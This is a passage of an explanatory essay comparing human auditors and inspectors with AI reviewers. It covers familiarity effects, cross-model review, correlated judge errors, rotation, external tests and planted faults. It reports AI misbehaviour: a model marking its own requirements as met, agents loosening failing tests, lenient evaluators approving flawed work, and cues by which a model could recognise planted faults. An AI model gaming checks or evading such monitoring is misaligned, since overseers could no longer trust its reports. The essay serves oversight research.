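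Most older studies found that audits were better in longer relationships, and opponents of rotation relied on them. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, showed that this evidence is unreliable because the companies and auditors that stayed together longer differed from other pairs from the start, in ways related to the usual measures of quality. When Zhou and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between pairs, they found no evidence that quality rose or fell with tenure.

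Gipper and colleagues found a similar problem with partners. About 38% of the partner changes in their data came before the five-year limit. When an early change had no ordinary reason, such as retirement or promotion, the audits just before it were worse than usual, with more corrected accounts and more faults found by inspectors. Bad audits seem to have cut some partners' terms short. Anyone who compared short terms with long ones without knowing this would have blamed the bad audits on inexperience.

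It is harder to say whether selection also explains Singer and Zhang's result. They ruled out one form of it by measuring tenure only up to the year in which an error began, so the length of the error can't have shortened the relationship. But they still compared different companies. If companies that keep their auditors longer also have more complicated accounts, errors will last longer there whoever does the audit. Singer and Zhang adjusted for size and the number of business lines, and adjustments like these removed a good part of the raw gap. Complexity they couldn't measure might account for some of the rest, as they acknowledge.

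Comparing each auditor-client pair with itself over time would settle this, but most companies appear in the sample only once, so there is usually no earlier error to compare. The Andersen test is less prone to selection bias because the clients were forced to leave. A new auditor probably does find some long-running errors sooner. The evidence that auditors steadily get worse is much weaker, because the strongest of it compares different companies, and studies that follow the same relationships over time mostly find no change.

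Economic modelling doesn't support the claim either. *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting* (Cheynel and Zhou, 2024) models how US companies and audit firms choose each other. In the model, longer tenure lowers costs and improves audits, while compulsory changes of firm lead to more misstatements. This result depends on how well the model represents the market, but it shows that a sensible model of the industry can favor keeping the same audit firm.

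Evidence from countries that have required companies to change audit firms is mixed. In Italy, which has required it since 1975, one study found lower-quality accruals in the first three years with a new firm. In South Korea, another found no significant improvement. A Spanish study found no difference between audits before and after the country dropped its rotation rule, but no company had ever had to obey the rule.

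Florio reviewed 128 studies of compulsory rotation published from 2000 to 2022. Favourable and unfavourable findings were roughly equal in number up to 2015. Since then, favourable findings have slightly outnumbered unfavourable ones, at least in Europe, Australasia and the Middle East. The results depended on the country, the method and whether the study concerned partners or firms. The slight lead for rotation is weak evidence, because a count like this gives a questionnaire about auditors' opinions the same weight as an analysis of thousands of audits, and questionnaires were the most common method in the Middle East and Africa.

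### Inspectors who come back to the same site

Accounting has a further difficulty, which is that nobody knows how many errors a set of accounts contains. Factories are sometimes easier to judge.

Many clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, when they had less experience or training, and when the supplier rather than the brand paid for the audit. Returning to the same factory therefore seems to make auditors less likely to find problems, even though experience of the job seems to help.

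A shorter list of violations may be just as good, though. The factory has had time since the last visit to fix what the auditor found, and a returning auditor may sensibly stop listing trivial points. As with the food inspectors' citations, we can't tell from the reports alone how many violations there really were. The authors evidently think returning auditors miss things. A later Harvard Business School summary of Short and Toffel's work recommends unannounced visits by people who are new to the factory.

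Medical devices offer a better test, because a faulty device may eventually be recalled whatever the inspector thought of the plant. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, used recalls to check inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They examined 4,767 inspections over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

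The result of an investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted later recalls well, but results from the same investigator's repeat inspections were much less predictive. Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that the risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits by the same investigator, whatever the results. The risk was 57% higher after a third visit, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*.

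This is the most direct evidence that returning reviewers get worse at telling good from bad, because the investigators' verdicts became less informative. If the investigators had only become more lenient, they would have passed more plants, but the plants they still failed should have been the worst ones, so the verdicts would have kept much of their predictive value. In signal detection terms, the decline looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a stricter criterion for failing a plant, although leniency alone could also have this effect if the verdicts hardly ever varied.

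The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones. The study's evidence about repetition therefore comes mostly from comparing first and second visits. Establishing a steady decline over many visits would require many more long runs of visits by the same investigator.

These were also ordinary inspections, not an experiment. If the FDA tended to send the same person back to plants that worried it, those plants would have more recalls without any failing on the investigator's part. The publisher's projection that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total, assumes that the investigator's familiarity is the cause. Confirming it would take a trial with randomly assigned investigators.

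Still, the findings on device inspections and audits needn't conflict. An FDA investigator works alone or with a small team, and may return to a plant without anyone checking the result. An audit partner has a review partner, changing staff, a regulator who inspects the work, and a successor who will see the files on a set date. Gipper and colleagues give this close supervision as one reason they found no decline. Familiarity may do the most harm when nobody else checks the work, as is usually the case when an agent reviews itself.

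### Which causes an AI reviewer could share

Fees and friendship have no evident counterpart in a language model. A model has no income that depends on keeping a client, and with fixed weights it can't grow fond of anyone between reviews. Self-attribution bias may look like loyalty, but it is present at the first review and isn't known to build up. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has shown how much pay arrangements matter among people, and a training reward is perhaps the nearest thing a model has to a fee. The Cohere model that learned to mark its own requirements as met was in effect setting its own reward. But the pressure from a reward acts during training and doesn't increase with each later review.

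The departing partner's fear of embarrassment is also hard to reproduce in an AI agent. A developer could tell an agent that another reviewer will check its verdicts tomorrow. But the Chinese partners had careers and reputations to protect, so their extra care gives little reason to expect the same from an agent.

Familiarity with the records is a more plausible problem. A returning auditor has a settled view of the company and interprets new figures to fit it. An agent can form a similar view from its notes, its summaries or the earlier part of a long session. If the notes describe a backup job as reliable, the agent may treat a missing backup as a glitch. A description like this can be as reassuring as a recorded verdict.

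The agent may also inherit its procedures. Singer and Zhang's complacent auditor keeps applying the same steps after the accounting problems have changed, and a heartbeat with a fixed checklist does this by design. If an agent's checklist from its first week covers failed tests and unanswered messages, and the agent gains permission to make payments in its fifth week, the review will be as thorough as before but will miss every faulty payment, which lowers its hit rate. More attention from the same reviewer wouldn't help unless somebody, or the agent itself, revised the list.

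People acquire useful knowledge and bad assumptions together, so a regulator who removes an auditor loses both. The two are easier to separate in an agent, because whatever it has learned about a project since training is in text that somebody can read and edit. A new session that starts from the old notes is rather like a new partner at the same audit firm, with the old files, much the same training and probably similar blind spots. A new session without the notes avoids their assumptions but has to go through the slow process of learning the project again every time, as a new auditor does in the first year.

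Selection could mislead developers too. Agents that run for months are likely to be the ones doing well, because people shut down or restart those that go wrong. Reviews late in these long runs would show fewer faults and a higher approval rate even if every reviewer had stayed the same, just as the orderly companies made long-serving auditors look good. A developer testing whether reviews decay should therefore follow the same agents from the first week to the last, including those that were shut down.

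## Whether a different reviewer does better

Replacing an AI reviewer may take only a line of configuration, whereas replacing an auditor means finding another person or firm. A developer can start the same model in a fresh session, give it a reviewer's instructions, switch to another company's model, poll several models, or change models on a schedule. Each of these changes makes the reviewer less like the agent whose work it reviews.

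### The same model, starting fresh

In Khullar and colleagues' coding test, GPT-5 regained almost all of its ability to spot its own broken patches when it reviewed them in a fresh session, without the conversation in which it had written them. Later results are less encouraging. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten recent models review code for real software projects. For each model, they paired 109 faulty pieces of code that it had submitted as finished with correct answers it had given to the same requests. The reviewers worked in fresh sessions, didn't know who had written the code, and could write and run their own tests.

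The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty code, but only 37% to 52% of other models' faulty code. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. Because they flagged less of their own code whether it was faulty or correct, the results suggest that they apply a higher threshold for flagging it, not that they are less able to tell faulty code from correct code. Perhaps when a request leaves a detail open, a model accepts the choice it would have made itself. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, accepting 91% of its own faulty code and 75% of other models', and four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

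Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. Claude's F1 score, which rewards errors found and penalises false alarms, was 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference well within chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session. The evidence for using a fresh session is therefore clearest for repeated reviews, although Song could not check the Claude records against the model's raw output.

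### The same model as a dedicated reviewer

In the app-building system that Anthropic described in March 2026, a separate agent took over the reviewing. Before each sprint, the generator and this evaluator, both running Claude, agreed in writing on what the sprint had to deliver. The agreement for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used browser-control software to click through the running application as a user would, and also tested the server and the database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator got detailed criticism.

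Separation alone didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so subtler bugs got through. The engineer read its logs, found cases where a person would have judged differently, and rewrote its instructions to correct those judgments. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, although the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

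The engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Stricter instructions can help with faults the evaluator has already found, but to help it catch a bug in a feature it never opened, the instructions must also tell it where to look.

A single agent built a game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full system built one with playable games, at more than 20 times the cost. This is an engineering report on a few runs, and the planning agent, the written agreements and the browser tests may all have contributed to the improvement. The evaluator became less useful as models improved. With Opus 4.6, it was "unnecessary overhead" for tasks that the model handled well alone, but it still caught gaps in harder projects, such as a music program whose record button didn't record.

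An instruction that helps a reviewer catch more faults can also cause more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed short programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed all the tests Haiku could see, though some failed hidden tests. When Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to find what the visible tests did not cover, the share of faulty programs it flagged rose by 31 percentage points and the share of correct programs it flagged rose by 21. Much of the gain therefore came from the reviewer flagging programs more readily. In a smaller test, Dong could not establish that the added sentence led to better programs after a revision.

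Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put one agent in charge of another in a real business. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the project's second phase, an agent called Seymour Cash became the shop's chief executive, partly to curb Claudius's discounts and giveaways. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full price of an item.

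The approval rate alone can't show that Seymour Cash was rubber-stamping, because Anthropic doesn't report how many requests deserved approval or whether the rate changed over time. The growth in refunds is more informative, since it suggests that much of the generosity took another form. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, and says the two agents share blind spots because they run on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion order months in advance, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

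### A different model

A model from another company might notice what the author's own model overlooks. Dong tested this on scientific code written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku and GPT-5.6 Terra each read every program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any of the eight readings flagged it. When the task was described clearly, the GPT model flagged about 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones, while Haiku flagged about 26% and 18%. The GPT model flagged more programs overall, but it was also better at telling faulty programs from correct ones (d′ of roughly 0.97 against 0.27). However, Haiku is a small model and ran with different sampling settings, so the GPT model's advantage may have come from greater ability rather than from being a different model.

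Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two strong models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them and returned a corrected program wherever it thought one was needed. The table shows the share of final programs that passed a hidden set of tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
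|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it repaired 21 and broke 6. Claude reviewed the same programs, repairing 26 and breaking 5, so GPT-5.5 got most of the available improvement from reviewing itself. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. A different reviewer therefore did harm when it was the weaker programmer, which fits Cuadron and Gupta's test, where GPT models readily rejected other models' correct code.

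None of the ten models in that test reviewed well. Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting 23% of the faulty code and 8% of the correct code. The other Claude models, GLM and Kimi rejected just 5% to 11% of the faulty code. The GPT models rejected 45% to 60% of it, but they also rejected 42% to 58% of the correct code. The faults were hard to find because each author had submitted the code believing it was finished, but an agent that reviews its own finished work faces the same kind of fault.

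Some faults may be impossible for any reviewer to catch if it has only the written request to judge by. In Dong's test of general programs, 57 of the 110 faulty programs went undetected in every reading by models from three families. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the request left unclear what the program should do.

Adding a different model as a second reviewer may work better than switching to it. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the planted errors, depending on the run, while two fresh reviews by Claude found between 30.0% and 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain much of the gain.

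### When reviewers miss the same faults

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose that each misses a share p of the faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of faults that both miss is then

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The term p² is the share of faults both reviewers would miss by chance, and the rest comes from shared errors. If each reviewer misses 20% of the faults, two independent reviewers both miss 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12%. Out of every 20 faults that one reviewer misses, an independent second reviewer would catch 16, but a correlated reviewer would catch only 8.

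If either reviewer's flag is enough to stop the work, a second reviewer also adds false alarms. The table applies the formula to two reviewers, each with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, as in the earlier example. It assumes that the two reviewers' misses are as correlated as their false alarms.

| Reviewers | Faults missed | Sound items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 10% | 2.12 |
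| Two, correlation 0 | 4% | 19% | 2.63 |
| Two, correlation 0.21 | 7% | 17% | 2.40 |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 13% | 14% | 2.21 |
| Two, correlation 0.95 | 19% | 10% | 2.13 |

The correlations above zero are close to ones that researchers have measured. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average of 0.21 among ten judges, which were five small open models with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with known answers. Hossain and colleagues then converted the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

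n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/ρ, or just under 5.

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on a set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies didn't help much in this test, since leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

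Errors overlapped far less between leading models and small open ones, with a correlation of 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 was therefore equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok, because the small models were much less accurate. On a second set of pairs, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

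Asking the same model again helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had individual models judge each pair of responses several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. On one set of pairs, the correlation between a model's errors across repeated judgments was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. With the smallest Qwen3 model, taking five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

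Other panels show much the same loss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine older models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every set of questions. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time on the main set. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though that panel did beat each of its individual judges. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a different company's model can sometimes be a more independent reviewer.

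These panels classified sentences, labelled products or compared responses. None looked for faults in an agent's work, where the correlations may differ. Dong's review of general programs comes closer. It counted a program as flagged if any reading flagged it. Eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling 20 readings by three families of models raised those figures to 48.2% and 36.0%. By the usual formula, d′, which measures how well a reviewer separates faulty programs from correct ones, fell from about 0.47 to 0.31, so the panel caught more faults by flagging more programs of both kinds. Switching to a stronger reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to work better. When each model did four readings, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra and raised about as many false alarms, although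 Dong treats this comparison as exploratory.

### Changing the reviewer on a schedule

Rotation is like a panel spread over time. If one model reviews a project this week and another reviews it next week, both get a chance to catch a bug that is still there, and the developer pays for only one review at a time. The bug may go unnoticed a week longer than it would with a panel. If an action does its harm at once, such as deleting a database, next week's reviewer can't prevent it.

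The corrections that followed changes of audit partner suggest that this benefit doesn't require the first reviewer to have become worse. But a reviewer can become worse without changing if the work it judges changes. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes training an image generator with a fixed judge, which agreed less and less with an outside panel as the generator changed. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly. Over five rounds, the peak correlation between the judge's scores and the panel's fell from 0.50 to 0.19. A developer who upgrades an agent's model but keeps the old reviewer might see a similar decline.

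Rotation also has drawbacks, and one is lost knowledge of the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested agents that acted on reports from a judge who lacked the material the agent worked from. On two of three sets of tasks, the work ended up worse than it had started. On instruction following, acting on the reports gave worse results than having no report, and the damage grew with each round, because acting on a mistaken report introduces new defects. More capable judges didn't make up for the missing material.

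A new reviewer therefore needs the original requirements and the evidence, even if the developer withholds the old verdicts. Song, by contrast, found that hiding the original request from outside reviewers made little difference, but many of Song's planted errors, such as internal contradictions, were visible in the documents themselves.

Scores from different reviewers are also hard to compare. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models marked the same answers out of ten. One small model's answers averaged 8.39 when Llama marked them and 5.99 when Claude did.

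Approval rates can change just as much. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, where half of the code was faulty, replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-6 Astra would have lowered the approval rate from about 97% to about 41%. A developer who saw that drop would be right to conclude that the old reviewer had been rubber-stamping, but wrong to infer that the new one was catching the faults, because GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as faulty code.

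As a precaution, the outgoing and incoming reviewers can judge the same items for a while, which shows how much of a change in the scores comes from the reviewer. To protect average scores, Zhu and colleagues assign judges to items in strict turn, with one judge per answer. Each judge marks an equal share, so the differences in strictness cancel out. With five judgments per question, this method named the wrong model as best in 20% of trials, compared with 51% when a single judge marked everything. It can't correct an error that all the judges share, or show a developer whether to trust the verdict on a particular item.

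Zhu and colleagues rotated judges across the items of one evaluation, but nobody seems to have tested scheduled rotation of AI reviewers over time. The closest experiment, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), alternated two checkers during training, one flawed and one always right. Using the correct checker every tenth step mostly solved the problem where the flawed one had made learning stall. Where the flawed checker had made training collapse, the collapse was prevented only by using the correct one every second step. A developer who rotates ordinary models has no reviewer that is always right, so the benefit would probably be smaller. A trial of rotation would have to compare the rotating reviewers with each of the same models working alone throughout. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the arrival of a better model for a benefit of rotation.

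## Checks that do not rest on the agent's opinion

Changing the reviewer replaces one model's opinion with another's, but a developer can also use checks that depend much less on any model's opinion. A software test or a measurement can show directly whether the work is sound. Planting known faults in the work shows how many the reviewer misses, and re-checking a random sample of its past approvals shows whether they were deserved.

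### Evidence from outside the model

A model that rereads its own work can draw only on its training and the text itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve answers through written feedback, points out that if an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, its own critique can't supply the missing fact. The model can get that fact by running the program or looking up the figure.

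Outside help doesn't always improve the answer, though. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared several correction methods, with and without outside help. On a set of factual questions, one method with outside help raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 75.8% to 89.0%. Another, CRITIC, which bases the model's critique on results from tools, lowered it to 69.3%. On school mathematics, the first method raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.9%, while CRITIC lowered it to 69.1%. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, improved from about 31% to 51% on one test by revising its answers without outside help, but hardly changed on two others.

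These mixed results could mean that the feedback was poor or that the models used it badly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the first possibility in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count, required words, or a limit on sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every rule the draft still broke. The model could revise up to eight times.

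The final draft met all the rules in 99.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 99.0% for Claude Opus 5, and 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model. Size explained only part of the difference, because on word-count tasks that started from the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% of the time and the larger Qwen3 14B only 17%. Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word. Another Qwen model typically left the length unchanged when told to add up to 20 words or cut up to 10.

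The best current models can therefore act on complete and correct feedback, at least on short texts. The harder problem for an agent built on one of them is getting such feedback, because no program lists everything wrong with a real project. Jiang and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without feedback, so their results show how well models use a checker but not how much the checker improves their work.

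Part of the gain from a checker can come from extra attempts. Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time and learns nothing from its failures. If a test can recognise a correct solution, the chance of finding one within five independent attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The test makes the system much more reliable without improving the model's ability to judge its own work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) warns that gains from outside feedback don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. A developer who later removed the test to save money would probably lose the gain.

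An outside check can also help estimate what share of faults a reviewer will never see, which the developer can't learn from the reviewer's own log. Suppose a set of tests finds 20 faults in a draft, and the developer doesn't show the reviewer the results. If six of the 20 remain when the reviewer stops finding anything, it probably can't see about 30% of faults of that kind. This estimate assumes that the tests are equally likely to find faults the reviewer can see and faults it can't. If the same model wrote the tests, they may miss the same faults as the reviewer, which would make the estimate too low.

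### Passing a weak test

An agent can pass a test without doing the job. If the only test of a sorting program checks that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will pass. An agent could also, in good faith, write a program that passes because it sorts short lists correctly, but crashes on long ones. The word-count tasks have the same weakness, since a text can meet every rule and still be nonsense.

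Hidden tests, like those that exposed some of Haiku's programs in Dong's experiments, are harder to satisfy accidentally or deliberately, because the agent can't shape its work around them. They stay hidden only if the feedback is sparse, because an agent that receives a detailed report of each failure can gradually work out what they contain.

An agent that can edit the tests may delete or loosen one that fails. To prevent this, the software can run the tests from a copy that the agent can't change. Trying out the finished product checks more than a fixed list of tests does, but what it finds depends on where the tester looks. Anthropic's evaluator clicked through the application like a user and still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

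Outside information can also be wrong or hostile. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on avoiding dangerous websites, picking the best deal among online listings, and choosing the one code change that fixed a security flaw. The models solved roughly 70% of the tasks on their own, but malicious advice from another model cut their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. Someone's report that the tests passed is therefore much weaker evidence than the test output.

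### Planted threats in baggage

Tests can't show whether a reviewer notices faults that no test covers. Planting faults is a way to check this, and airports have used the method for years. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the threat was artificial. This gives the airport a hit rate for each screener, which it could not calculate from real bombs.

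*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Artificial threats may also improve detection by making threats less rare, since people miss a larger share of rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe, the psychologist whose team measured that effect with simulated luggage, worked with colleagues to test seven ways to reduce it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection, and false alarms rose too. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right.

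Wolfe's team also had newly trained airport screeners search five sets of images. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, where banned objects were rare again.

Feedback seems to work by teaching people how common targets are, so it can also do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with no consistent change in sensitivity. The shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every item, which mostly confirms that nothing was there when nearly every item is sound. Other differences between the studies may explain part of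 this gap. Still, the result suggests that repeatedly confirming that nothing was wrong could make a human reviewer laxer, while feedback during a burst of faults does the opposite.

Planted targets can also be spread through ordinary work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one in ten ordinary searches contained a T. Adding 50 searches with feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones. The hit rate rose whether the added searches came in a burst, with a T in half of them, or were scattered, with a T in every one.

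In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. The benefit grew with the share of planted targets that matched the real one. In an eye-tracking version, the overall hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, mainly because people looked at more of the targets. They were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

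The planted targets helped even when nobody told the students which trials contained them. Feedback seemed to matter most for the kind of target that was rarely planted. False alarms didn't rise in any of the experiments, which Becker and colleagues interpret as better sensitivity. But false alarms were so rare that a small shift in the students' threshold for reporting a target would have been hard to detect.

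It isn't clear how much of this carries over to real work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted artificial threats compared with those that had not, but performance data from the system are classified. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

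### Planted faults for AI reviewers

AI developers first used planted faults on a large scale to train critics. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that wrote critiques of code. People inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then wrote critiques as if they had found the bugs themselves. The developers could then judge the model's critiques against known bugs. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred the critic's comments to human ones in 63% of cases. This suggests that some of the skill carried over from planted bugs to natural ones, although the preference rate doesn't measure how many bugs the critic caught. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist.

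More recent researchers, including Tosato, Song, and Martin and Roger, have mostly used planted faults to measure reviewers. Martin and Roger trained a model on planted harmful actions, and it improved mainly on very similar cases, much as the students who saw only planted Ts got no better at finding Os.

Planted targets make people expect more targets, and they carry that expectation into the next item. This effect may be missing in an AI reviewer, because a model that starts each review in a fresh session carries nothing over from the last one. To create a similar expectation, the developer would have to put examples of recent faults into the prompt or state how common faults are. That might make the model flag faults more readily, but it could also raise false alarms, as Wolfe's bursts did. For AI reviewers, planted faults are therefore better established as a way to measure review performance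 than as a way to improve it.

The measurement is less reliable when the planted faults are unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 artificial threat images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat seemed to float or pass through another object, or because it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. That included 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

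Unrealistic images can inflate the score. If the screeners had caught every threat in the unrealistic third, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Screeners might also learn to look for flaws in the projection, which would raise their scores without improving safety.

A model has similar clues that a fault was planted. A bug inserted by hand may clash with the style of the surrounding code, and the project's history may show the one-line edit that introduced it. Inserted faults may also fail to trigger self-attribution bias, since they aren't the model's own work. The most realistic test material is probably the agent's own past mistakes, such as the faulty code, submitted as finished, that Cuadron and Gupta used. A developer can restore such a mistake and see whether the reviewer catches it, as long as nothing in the notes or files reveals it.

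Planted faults also need to stay out of the finished product. Airports add a threat to the X-ray image without putting anything in the bag. A developer can likewise plant the fault in a copy of the work and show the reviewer only that copy.

### How many planted faults it takes

Small tests give rough answers. Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted faults, a hit rate of 80%. A standard formula for the range of true hit rates that would fit this result is

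[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.80), n is the number of faults (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 63% to 90%. A reviewer that misses more than a third of faults and one that misses a tenth could both produce this score.

Detecting decay requires two such tests. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from a true hit rate p₁ to a lower rate p₂, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a developer needs about

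n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

faults in each period, where m is the average of the two rates. For a fall from 80% to 50%, this gives 39 in each period. A fall to 65% takes 138, and a fall to 70% takes about 290. The faults also have to be reasonably independent. Thirty-nine variations on one bug tell the developer little more than whether the reviewer can see that bug.

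Reaching these numbers at an airport takes time. An agent with a half-hourly heartbeat makes 48 checks a day, so if one check in 50 contained a planted fault, reaching 39 planted faults would take almost six weeks. Planting them more often would make faults far more common than they really are.

A decline in review quality is easier to test for in an AI agent than in a person, because a developer can copy the agent. The developer saves the agent's full context, notes and files in the first week and again in the sixth. Dozens of copies of each version can then each review work containing a different planted fault, all on the same afternoon and without disturbing the live agent. Using the same set of faults for both versions keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. The result applies only to that agent's history, so a general claim about decline would need copies of many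 agents.

Planted faults measure the reviewer's hit rate but not its false alarms, so a reviewer that had begun to flag everything would get a perfect score. A developer can count false alarms by investigating the items the reviewer flags in ordinary work and recording how many had nothing wrong with them.

### Random re-checks with consequences

Planted faults measure how a reviewer handles artificial cases, while a random re-check tests whether real approvals were right. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best evidence on such re-checks, from a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

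Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Because the factory chose and paid the auditor, a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

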